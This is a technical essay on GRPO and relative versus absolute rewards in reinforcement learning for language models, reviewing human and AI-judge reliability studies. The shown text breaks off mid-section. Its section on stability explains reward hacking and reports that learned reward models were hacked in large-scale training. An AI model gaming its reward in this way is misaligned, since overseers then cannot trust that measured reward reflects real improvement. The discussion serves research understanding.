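# Relative and Absolute Rewards: Learning from Rankings Within a Group of Responses

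## How a model learns from several answers to one prompt

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Most developers then add reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many current methods draw several answers to the same prompt and judge each by how it compares with the others. People who favour these relative rewards claim that they are easier to obtain than estimates of each answer's quality on a fixed scale, and that training on them is more stable. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "relative" and "stable" mean, since each word can refer to several different things.

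### Rewards, updates and baselines

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The *reward* r(x, y) is the number that the scoring procedure gives a response. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, distinguishes the two usual sources of rewards. One is a *reward model*, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Developers train it on human preferences. The other is a *verifiable reward*, which comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by matching its final answer against a known solution or by running its code against tests.

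Most of the algorithms in use belong to the policy-gradient family, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces to one shape:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make response y more likely. The number A sets how far to move them, and a negative A reverses the direction.

The simplest choice is to let A be the reward itself. If four responses to a maths problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the algorithm pushes up the probability of the two correct ones and applies no push to the two wrong ones. If we add 100 to every reward, it pushes all four up almost equally hard, even though the responses are the same. Averaged over very many samples, the extra pushes cancel, because probabilities must sum to one and so cannot all rise. Over four samples they do not cancel, and the update mostly reflects which responses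 happened to be sampled.

The standard fix is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. A baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change the average update, because the expected value of ∇ log π(y | x) under the policy is Σ π ∇ log π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0. A good baseline reduces the variance, which is how much the update differs from one batch of samples to the next. The natural choice is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. The reward minus this average is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response did than the policy usually does.

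However, the policy's average reward on a given prompt is unknown. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default algorithm in the early work on human feedback, estimates it with a *value model*, a second network that is usually about as large as the policy. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. Training a second network takes a lot of memory. By Wolfe's rule of thumb, a network in training needs about 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, compared with 2 for a network that only runs. The value model is also hard to train well. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DeepSeekMath* that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which gives the value model little information for learning to predict accurately at every other token. Long chains of reasoning seem to make this harder. DeepSeek-AI observed in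 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes a half-finished response a poor guide to the final reward.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A second difficulty for the value model comes from the reward model. Developers rarely ask people to grade a response on a scale. They show two responses to one prompt and ask which is better, and then fit a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

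P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula predicts that a wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all pairs in the dataset. The trained model scores one response at a time, although it was trained only on comparisons.

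The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model that gives 102 and 101 fits the data as well as one that gives 2 and 1. Because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. Adding 100 to the scores for one prompt and subtracting 7 from the scores for the next doesn't affect the fit.

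In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) called two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. They proved that PPO, starting from the same value model, can make different updates for equivalent rewards. The advantage stays the same only if the value model's prediction shifts by exactly that constant, and the value model has to learn this shift from data. The error probably shrinks as the value model learns, so the theorem identifies a source of error but gives little information about its size. Their algorithm, P3O, samples two responses and uses only the difference in reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's responses won 57.0% of comparisons against PPO's on a dataset of people's questions about a wide range of topics.

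The constant carries some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied a task that compares scores across prompts. They pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30% for use as training data. People had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers then subtracted from every score the mean score of some separately sampled responses to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six of their main reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For the worst affected model, the drop was at least two-thirds of the gain from selecting by score rather than at random. The two largest drops were in models fitted to pairs, whose training leaves the constant free. Presumably the constant is informative because one network scores every prompt with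 the same weights, so whatever it learns about good responses carries over from one prompt to another.

So subtracting a prompt's mean reward discards information. This loss is a drawback when filtering a dataset, but it doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update because, by the baseline argument, a term that depends only on the prompt contributes nothing to it.

### One GRPO step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, removes the value model. It samples several responses to a prompt and uses their mean reward to estimate the policy's average reward on that prompt. One step runs as follows, again with four responses that earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

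1. The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt. Here G is 4; Shao and colleagues used 64, and DeepSeek-AI used 16 for its R1 models.
2. A checker or a reward model scores each response, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 0.5, which leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, and gets the advantages +1, −1, −1, +1. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gets about 0.58, and so advantages of ±0.87.)
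5. It updates the weights, and every token of a response receives that response's advantage. As in PPO, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one step, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

With the raw rewards, the wrong answers got no push. Now they are pushed down as strongly as the right ones are pushed up.

Step 3 removes the per-prompt constant, because a reward minus the group mean equals the average of its differences from every reward in the group. For the first response, this is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Wu and colleagues derived the general version, in which subtracting the policy's expected reward turns the whole policy gradient into a sum over differences between pairs of responses. GRPO works well with Bradley-Terry reward models because it uses only differences between scores within a prompt, and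 only those differences are reliably meaningful. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) similarly notes that rewards under different prompts need not be on the same scale, and that GRPO doesn't require them to be.

If all four responses earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Some training recipes therefore discard such groups. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

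GRPO removes the value model but not the reward model. Wolfe says the belief that it removes the reward model is a common misconception, and the first GRPO experiments used a learned one. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a competition-level set. DeepSeek-AI later ran GRPO with right-or-wrong checks and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, and its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

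Neither result shows how much the relative baseline contributed. A comparison in the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* comes closer to measuring this. On competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, the parameter that controls how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions partway through a response. PPO nearly caught up when λ was set to 1.0, where the value model serves only as a baseline. On this evidence, GRPO's advantages over PPO are mostly that it needs less memory and tuning, and the difference in final quality is smaller than one might have guessed.

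### Three things called "relative"

The rewards in the worked example are absolute. The checker scored each response independently of the others, and a 1 means "correct" on every prompt. GRPO then used arithmetic to make the rewards relative. People also use "relative" for at least two other procedures, and evidence for one procedure often doesn't apply to the others.

Subtracting the group mean is the mildest way to make rewards relative. It removes the group's average level but keeps the differences between rewards, so a response that scored far above the others is still reinforced much more strongly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards but keeps the ratios between those differences.

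Keeping only the order also discards the distances between scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) sort responses by their reward-model scores and assign evenly spaced advantages from best to worst, regardless of the gaps between scores. They argue that a reward model fitted to pairs is good at identifying the better response but much less good at estimating how much better it is. With right-or-wrong rewards, this method would discard little, since a group of ones and zeros contains hardly any information beyond an order with many ties.

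Having a judge compare the responses directly changes the measurement. The two procedures above start from scores given to each response alone (*pointwise* judging), and sorting those scores does not remove their errors. A judge that sees two responses side by side (*pairwise*) or a whole group (*listwise*) may produce different and perhaps better information. Whether it does depends on how people and models judge, which can't be worked out from existing scores.

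### Four things called "stable"

Baselines are used to make updates stable by lowering their variance, so that a fresh sample of responses would have moved the weights in much the same direction. They do this even when the reward is a perfectly reliable check. The stability of the reward itself is a property of the judge, and means that the judge gives the same verdict when asked about the same responses again.

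Training can also be insensitive to the reward's scale. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of units. Using only the order of the rewards removes the effect of any distortion that preserves that order, such as a reward model exaggerating the differences among the responses it scores highest.

The last sense is resistance to *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. GRPO's arithmetic offers no obvious protection against this. If a reward model overrates a certain phrasing, the responses that use it score highest in their group, and the update makes that phrasing more common. While using GRPO, DeepSeek-AI found learned reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale training, so it didn't use them for reasoning tasks. For the same reason, it used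 preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage.

A method can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Choi and colleagues present GOPO as more stable because it ignores badly calibrated reward magnitudes, which makes it insensitive to scale. But they also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that its updates have higher variance than GRPO's. With eight responses per prompt, the expected squared size of the random part of the update is about 1.7 times as large. The gap comes entirely from the wider spread of GOPO's advantages, which run from −2 to 2. Shrinking them to match GRPO's would remove the gap, so it acts more like a larger step size than a defect in ranking.

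### The claim as four premises

The case for relative rewards needs four separate premises:

1. Comparing responses is easier than scoring them. A judge, human or machine, can tell which of several responses is better more reliably than it can place one response on a fixed scale.
2. The update needs only relative information.
3. Little is lost when magnitudes are dropped and only the order remains.
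4. Reinforcing the better responses in each group makes useful behaviour more common.

The first two premises appear almost word for word as "key insights" in the documentation of OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool in which a language model scores a group of responses together: "Relative scoring is easier than absolute scoring" and "GRPO only needs relative scores". Not every method needs all four premises. RULER depends on the first, but it doesn't need the third because it passes the judge's scores to GRPO with their magnitudes intact. GOPO relies on the third but uses scores that a reward model gave each response separately.

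Wu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both motivate their work with the empirical claim that comparing responses is easier than scoring them individually. Wu and colleagues allow an exception for less ambiguous tasks such as mathematics, where graders can give partial credit.

The claim that the update needs only relative information is nearly a theorem if "relative" means differences between rewards, but it is false if "relative" means order. OpenPipe conflates the two when it says that, because GRPO normalises scores within a group, "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values". In an example from the RULER documentation, the judge gives three jokes scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the middle joke is neither reinforced nor discouraged. If the judge had given the middle joke 0.8, the ranking would be the same, but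 the advantages would be about +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40, and the policy would learn to write more jokes like the middle one. GRPO's update therefore depends on the spacing of the scores, and discarding that spacing requires a separate assumption.

The premise about useful behaviour is the easiest to take for granted. A group contains only responses the policy wrote, and those that score above the group's mean get positive advantages even if they are poor. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are poor and a judge scores them 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as when two of the answers were correct.

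## Whether people and AI judges compare more reliably than they score

The belief that people compare better than they score goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, according to Holmes, Black and Morin in *Rank ordering versus marking*. Thurstone studied how people rank sensory and psychological stimuli, and in 1927 he suggested that people may be more consistent when they judge two things against each other than when they judge each one alone.

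Thurstone also worked out how to turn comparisons into a scale. Suppose every item has a quality q, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference between their qualities plus some random noise with standard deviation σ. Then

P(a beats b) = Φ((q_a − q_b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. An item that is better by one σ wins about 84% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models has the same structure, with a slightly different curve in place of Φ.

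One explanation for why comparisons are less noisy comes from the psychologist Donald Laming, who argued in 2004 that no judgement is really absolute. Someone who scores an essay is still comparing it with an abstract standard they remember, which is harder than comparing it with a second essay on the desk.

An examiner who gives one essay 14 and another 16 has implied that the second is better. A test of whether judges compare more reliably than they score should therefore measure whether direct comparisons are right more often than the comparisons implied by separate scores.

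### Seven tasks with untrained judges

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran this test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. They randomly assigned each person either to answer questions with numbers or to see the same questions in pairs and say which had the larger answer. The tasks included estimating how much of a box a circle filled, counting misspelled words, guessing people's ages from photographs and judging the pitch of piano notes.

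To make the two versions comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. They took each person's answers to consecutive questions, noted which was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the seven tasks had known answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating image-search results for relevance, "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

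| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, sorted scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

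Direct comparisons had the lower error rate on every task, but the gap varied a lot. The sorted distance estimates were hardly better than random guessing, which gives an error rate of 50%, while direct comparisons of the same distances were wrong only 17% of the time. For the taglines the gap was two percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people in each version. The times make comparison look somewhat faster than it is, because one comparison covers two items and so people in that version probably had fewer answers to give.

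This result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no manipulation of data can add information about whatever the data describe. The theorem would make scores at least as informative as comparisons only if people compared items by privately scoring each one and checking which number is larger. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't work this way. Most people know that Tokyo is farther from London than Rome is, but many would struggle to give either distance in miles. Asking for both distances and sorting them adds the errors of two guesses that people don't need to make when asked directly which city is farther.

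The researchers sorted each person's own answers, so the answers of someone who overestimated every distance by a third would still have been in the right order. The errors that put answers in the wrong order must therefore have varied from one answer to the next. The usual argument for comparison, that it removes differences in how generously people score, can't explain these results.

So the first premise holds for untrained people on tasks like these. Scores may still be the better data overall, because a score from 0 to 100 can supply several bits of information and a comparison supplies at most one. Shah and colleagues also proved bounds on how much less noisy comparisons must be to make up for this.

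### Examiners and essays

Essays are more like a language model's responses than circles are, because essay quality has many aspects and experts disagree about it. In *comparative judgement*, examiners choose the better essay in each pair, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns their choices into one score per essay. Supporters of comparative judgement recommend it as a replacement for ordinary marking.

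Holmes and colleagues compared ranking with marking for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. They took 60 answers to each of three questions from AS-level history exams. Teams of 12 to 15 examiners put each set in order, using six or seven sample answers as fixed points, and separately judged pairs of answers online. Smaller teams had already marked the same answers in the ordinary way. The researchers measured how closely each examiner's order matched that of the principal examiner, who was in charge of the paper. On a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, the average was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that chance could easily explain. Examiners also agreed with each other about equally under both methods (0.52 and 0.53).

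This may slightly understate how well ranking works. Most of the examiners who ranked had never marked that paper. The few who had agreed more closely with the principal examiner (0.66 against 0.58), but with so few people this difference wasn't significant either.

The researchers pooled all the judgements under each method and used the results to predict students' marks on the other part of the exam. The three methods did about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58. The online comparisons had a reliability of almost 0.9, but that figure is for a scale built from about 23 to 27 comparisons per answer, while the figures of 0.5 to 0.6 are for individual examiners.

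In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher offered a rival explanation for the success of comparative judgement. Ordinary marking usually relies on one examiner per essay, while comparative judgement combines many verdicts using a statistical model. The pooling and the model may explain the success, and the act of comparing may add nothing.

Benton and Gallacher could check this because 17 examiners had each marked the same 150 English essays, and 16 other examiners had compared random pairs of them, with about 13 comparisons per essay. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one based on the marks. For example, if the tenth judge had compared essays 108 and 20, the winner became whichever essay the tenth marker had given the higher mark. Then they fitted the same statistical model to the artificial comparisons.

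To test the quality of the resulting scores, they correlated them with the students' marks on other English work. The correlations with coursework in the same subject were 0.48 for a single examiner's mark, 0.57 for real comparisons and 0.56 for artificial comparisons. For English literature, they were 0.54, 0.61 and 0.65. With fewer than 130 students, the differences between real and artificial comparisons mean little, but there is no sign that placing essays side by side improved the judgements.

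They also tried adjusting the single marks by subtracting each examiner's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO applies the same arithmetic to a group of rewards, but here it removes differences in how harshly examiners mark and how widely they spread their marks. The adjustment closed a third of the gap between single marking and comparative judgement for coursework, and half of it for literature.

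Comparing a pair of essays took 3.5 minutes, while marking one took an estimated 7 minutes. But comparing requires less detail than following a mark scheme, and that simplicity might explain the time saved. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with a much quicker form of absolute marking. Examiners gave each essay a score from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, which took about three minutes.

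Three of these quick marks per essay predicted a student's mark on a similar essay with a correlation of 0.71, and would take 157 hours for 1,000 essays. Pairwise comparison needed ten judgements per essay to reach the same correlation, which would take 304 hours. One quick mark predicted about as well as four comparisons. Each method was used on a different set of essays, and the differences in predictive value among the pooled methods weren't significant, so the time estimates are more reliable than the order of the methods by accuracy. Ranking essays in packs of ten predicted least well, with a correlation of at most 0.64, although the ordinary marks for that set of essays were also less predictive.

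Practice in comparing doesn't seem to improve scoring either. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019), ten examiners marked 50 history essays after the usual training and 50 after training based on ranking essays. Their marking was significantly less reliable after the ranking-based training, though it was slightly better at the extremes of the mark range.

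Comparison helped a lot on Mechanical Turk but only a little in the essay studies. My best guess from the set-ups is that the examiners already had a usable scale from their mark scheme, training and years of practice, while the Mechanical Turk workers had to invent one as they went along. Pooling may also hide part of the effect in the essay studies. With 13 judgements per essay, much of the noise in any one judgement averages out, so a modest advantage per judgement would be hard to see.

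### AI judges ranking whole systems

The strongest recent evidence for comparison by AI judges comes from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026). Anand studied benchmarks that rank systems by the average score a judge gives their responses to a set of prompts. In the main experiment, nine judge models scored responses from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on a scale from 0 to 5.

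Scores vary for several reasons, and Anand estimated how much each contributes. Two of the quantities matter most here. The variance σ_s² measures how much the systems differ in ways that the judges agree on. The variance σ_sj² measures how much individual judges favour or disfavour particular systems relative to the other judges. If one judge scores more and more prompts, the reliability of its ranking approaches

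σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Adding prompts reduces the error that comes from the benchmark's particular choice of prompts, but not the error from a judge's consistent preference for one system's style. If the variance from that preference equals the variance in the systems' true quality, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many prompts there are.

On prompts from MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges. Three of the nine were included as checks: a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798.

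Anand then ran a smaller experiment with pairwise judging. Four judges compared responses from 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. Judges that had disagreed about how many points a system deserved hardly disagreed about how often it beat the opponent. Excluding one system with incomplete data, σ_s² was 0.0801 and σ_sj² was 0.0011, which puts the ceiling at 0.0801 / 0.0812, or 0.986.

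This is a large effect, but the comparison with MT-Bench probably exaggerates it. The pairwise experiment used fewer systems and judges, and its prompts weren't necessarily from MT-Bench. Absolute scoring also did much better on other prompts. With the six current judges, its ceiling was 0.918 on prompts from Arena-Hard, another benchmark, and 0.929 on a set that Anand had chosen to separate systems well. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing Anand's general instructions with the benchmark's own, which include a scale from 1 to 10 and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. Vague scoring instructions may therefore cause a good part of the problem with absolute scores.

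Reliable judges can also be wrong. If every judge overrates long responses, they will agree with each other but share the same error. In a separate check on article summaries, Anand found that using more judges and articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the correlation with expert rankings rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

Pairwise judging also introduced *position bias*, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Separate scoring cannot have this error. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second.

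The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, swapping the order, and average the results. Suppose a response would win 60% of the time if order had no effect, and that appearing first raises this by 4.3 points while appearing second lowers it by the same amount. It then wins 64.3% of the time in first place and 55.7% in second, which averages to 60%. Swapping doubles the number of calls to the judge and requires a rule for pairs where the two verdicts conflict. The natural choice is to count these as ties. A rough correction without swapping would not work well, because the bias varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

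A more basic problem with applying these results to training is that Anand's judges ranked whole systems over many prompts, whereas GRPO needs a ranking of a few responses that one policy wrote to one prompt. These responses usually differ less than responses from different systems, and the judge's mistakes can't be averaged out over many prompts. Absolute scoring was already poor at separating similar systems. When Anand considered only ten leading models, differences between systems explained just 2.8% of the variation in MT-Bench scores. Pairwise judging did better than absolute scoring when Anand dropped the oldest models, with ceilings of 0.954 and 0.974 for the two presentation orders, but this test still compared different systems.

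### AI judges choosing between two responses

Experiments on individual pairs of responses are closer to what happens in training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs for which humans had already labelled the better response. The judges either scored the two responses separately or chose between them, and when choosing, they saw each pair in both orders. The table shows each judge's best accuracy with and without written reasoning.

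| Judge | RewardBench, scoring | RewardBench, choosing | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

GPT-4o, by far the strongest judge, did better at choosing between two responses than at scoring them, while the three small judges did better at scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second response in its prompt. If so, today's leading models should gain from comparison at least as much as GPT-4o did, but these results can't confirm that.

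Part of the apparent weakness of scoring comes from rounding. A judge that writes a whole number from 1 to 9 often gives two responses the same score. GPT-4o did this on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. But before writing a number, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the average weighted by these probabilities can separate responses that would otherwise tie. Using this average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Without averaging, GPT-4o's best accuracy from scoring was 85.1%, so averaging cut the advantage of choosing over scoring on RewardBench from 4.6 points to 2.5.

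The main evidence against comparison is that it can make judges easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, with instructions to leave the factual content unchanged, including any errors. When the judge evaluated the pair again, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses and in 9% when it scored them separately.

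Neither position bias nor random sampling explains the flips, because the researchers combined verdicts from both orders and read the judge's probabilities directly. All four judges showed the effect, including two with about 70 billion parameters (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). However, all four are older open-weight models, and current judges may resist such rewriting better.

A low flip rate can be misleading, because a judge that gave every response the same score would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this concern in a second experiment. They built pairs of responses to prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, and asked the judges to consider only whether a response followed the rules. When one response broke a rule, both methods usually identified the better one. When the researchers also made the rule-breaking response more assertive, pairwise judging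 became much less accurate, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The separate scores therefore reflected real differences, at least ones as clear as a broken rule. It is less certain that they would reflect the subtler differences between sibling responses.

When both responses followed every rule and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the two directly, the judges could declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time. A judge that has to pick a winner, or nearly always does, will find some reason to prefer one response, and if the two are equally good, that reason must be irrelevant.

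In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. About a third of the pairs never produced a dissenting verdict, while for 28% of them more than a fifth of the verdicts dissented. The same judges' separate scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, so many of these choices were between responses that the judges rated almost equally.

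Scoring would not have settled these cases either. When a judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the typical gap between the two responses. But two similar scores at least indicate a close call, while a single verdict doesn't show whether the winner was far better or the judge was nearly guessing. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it picks its most likely answer, reduced the dissenting verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, though this makes verdicts only more repeatable, not more accurate.

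Yagubyan also reports position bias in one judge, GPT-4o-mini, which preferred the response labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. But the order of presentation was random, and A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge may have favoured its own style rather than a position.

### Errors that comparison removes and adds

These results are easier to reconcile if we split a judge's score for response i into three parts:

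s_i = q_i + c + e_i

Here q_i is the quality of response i, c is any effect shared equally by every score in the group, such as a judge's leniency, and e_i is the error specific to response i. The difference between two scores is (q_i − q_j) + (e_i − e_j), because c cancels.

In exam marking, different people often mark different essays, so leniency varies from essay to essay and does not cancel. Comparison helps correct for this because the same person sees both essays, and adjusting each examiner's marks for leniency also helps. In most GRPO training, though, a single judge scores the whole group, so its leniency is part of c, and subtracting the group mean already removes it. Having the judge compare responses directly does nothing more to correct for leniency.

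Direct comparison can change the remaining error by replacing e_i − e_j with a new error, e_ij, specific to the pair. This error was clearly smaller on Mechanical Turk and a little smaller for GPT-4o. It was not visibly different for the trained examiners, and it was usually larger for the small judge models.

The new error can also make a judge's verdicts inconsistent. With separate scores, the errors in the differences between any three responses must cancel: (e_a − e_b) + (e_b − e_c) + (e_c − e_a) = 0, so scores always produce a consistent order. Errors in pairwise comparisons need not cancel, so a judge can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No ranking agrees with all three of these verdicts, which are called *intransitive*. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

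Some of this inconsistency may be noise. If three responses are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Counting wins hides the contradiction, since each response wins one comparison and loses one, leaving all three tied. That tie is reasonable if the responses are equally good, but if they aren't, the judge has missed a real difference.

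Showing the judge the whole group at once avoids cycles, because the judge has to return one order. But how it orders two responses can then depend on which others are present. In another experiment with the Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues kept two responses fixed and replaced the third. The judges reversed the order of the fixed pair in 7.1% to 10.5% of cases when the third response came last in the prompt, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first. When a policy is trained on such rankings, the same response can therefore be rewarded or penalised because of an unrelated change to another response in its group. These judges were only prompted, and training a judge to rank groups may reduce the problem.

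The harm from an added error depends on whether the error is random or consistent. Random reversals make updates noisier, but they do not push the policy in any particular direction, and repeated judging reduces them. Position bias has much the same effect if the order of the responses is random, because a response's position then does not depend on its content. A judge's preference for assertive responses is a consistent error that can push the policy toward assertiveness, and neither repeating the judgments nor swapping the order of the responses will remove it.

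## When a relative signal is less noisy than an absolute one

We can also work out when subtraction helps by splitting a judge's score into the response's quality, an error c shared by the whole group, and an error e_i specific to that response. Suppose c varies between groups with variance t², each e_i has variance s², and all these errors are independent with mean zero. A Bradley-Terry reward model adds to t² because its training leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined. A judge that is lenient about poetry also adds to t². A judge's irrelevant preference for one response's wording adds to s², as does the randomness in a judge model's output.

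### What subtraction removes and what it adds

A single absolute score has the error c + e_i, with variance t² + s². In the difference between two scores, c cancels but two individual errors remain, so its error has variance 2s². The difference therefore has less error than an absolute score only if 2s² < t² + s², or equivalently t² > s². The correlation between the errors of two responses in a group is t² / (t² + s²), so it must exceed one half.

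Subtracting the group mean leaves less noise than subtracting one sibling's score, because the siblings' errors partly average out. The remaining error is (1 − 1/G)e_i minus 1/G times the sum of the other errors. Its variance is s²[(1 − 1/G)² + (G − 1)/G²], which simplifies to s²(1 − 1/G). The table gives the error variances for a group of eight with s = 1.

| Signal | t = 2 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
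| One absolute score | 5 | 1.25 |
| Difference between two scores | 2 | 2 |
| Score minus the group mean | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Score minus the mean of the other seven | 1.14 | 1.14 |

When t = 0.5, taking a difference removes an error variance of 0.25 and adds one of 1, so it makes the signal worse.

The figure of 0.875 makes the relative signal look slightly less noisy than it is. It is lower than the variance of e_i alone, and subtracting other responses' scores could not reduce the variance below that level. Each response's own score is part of the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes an eighth of the response's own quality along with an eighth of its error. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that this shrinks the expected policy gradient to (G − 1)/G of its true size. The shrinkage is the same for every response, so it acts like a slightly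 smaller step size.

Subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 scores avoids the shrinkage and gives an error variance of s²G/(G − 1). This is lower than t² + s² whenever the errors correlate above 1/G. That threshold is one-half for two responses, 0.125 for eight, and below 0.02 for the 64 that Shao and colleagues used. In a large group, subtraction therefore reduces noise even when the shared error is small.

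Statisticians face the same choice in clinical trials, where they can compare patients' final measurements or their changes since the start. If the starting and final measurements each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the change has variance 2(1 − ρ), which is below 1 only when ρ exceeds one half. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) describes a third option, adjusting for the starting value by regression, which in effect subtracts only part of it. In large samples this reduces the variance to 1 − ρ², which is never higher than with either of the other methods.

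One could likewise subtract only part of a prompt's mean score, and the best fraction would depend on the purpose. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned this fraction for selecting responses across prompts, zero was best for nearly every reward model. But subtracting the whole mean loses nothing in a GRPO update.

### Sorting the same scores

If the aim is only to find the better of two siblings, t doesn't matter, because the shared error moves both scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The individual errors can still change the order, and sorting the scores cannot remove them.

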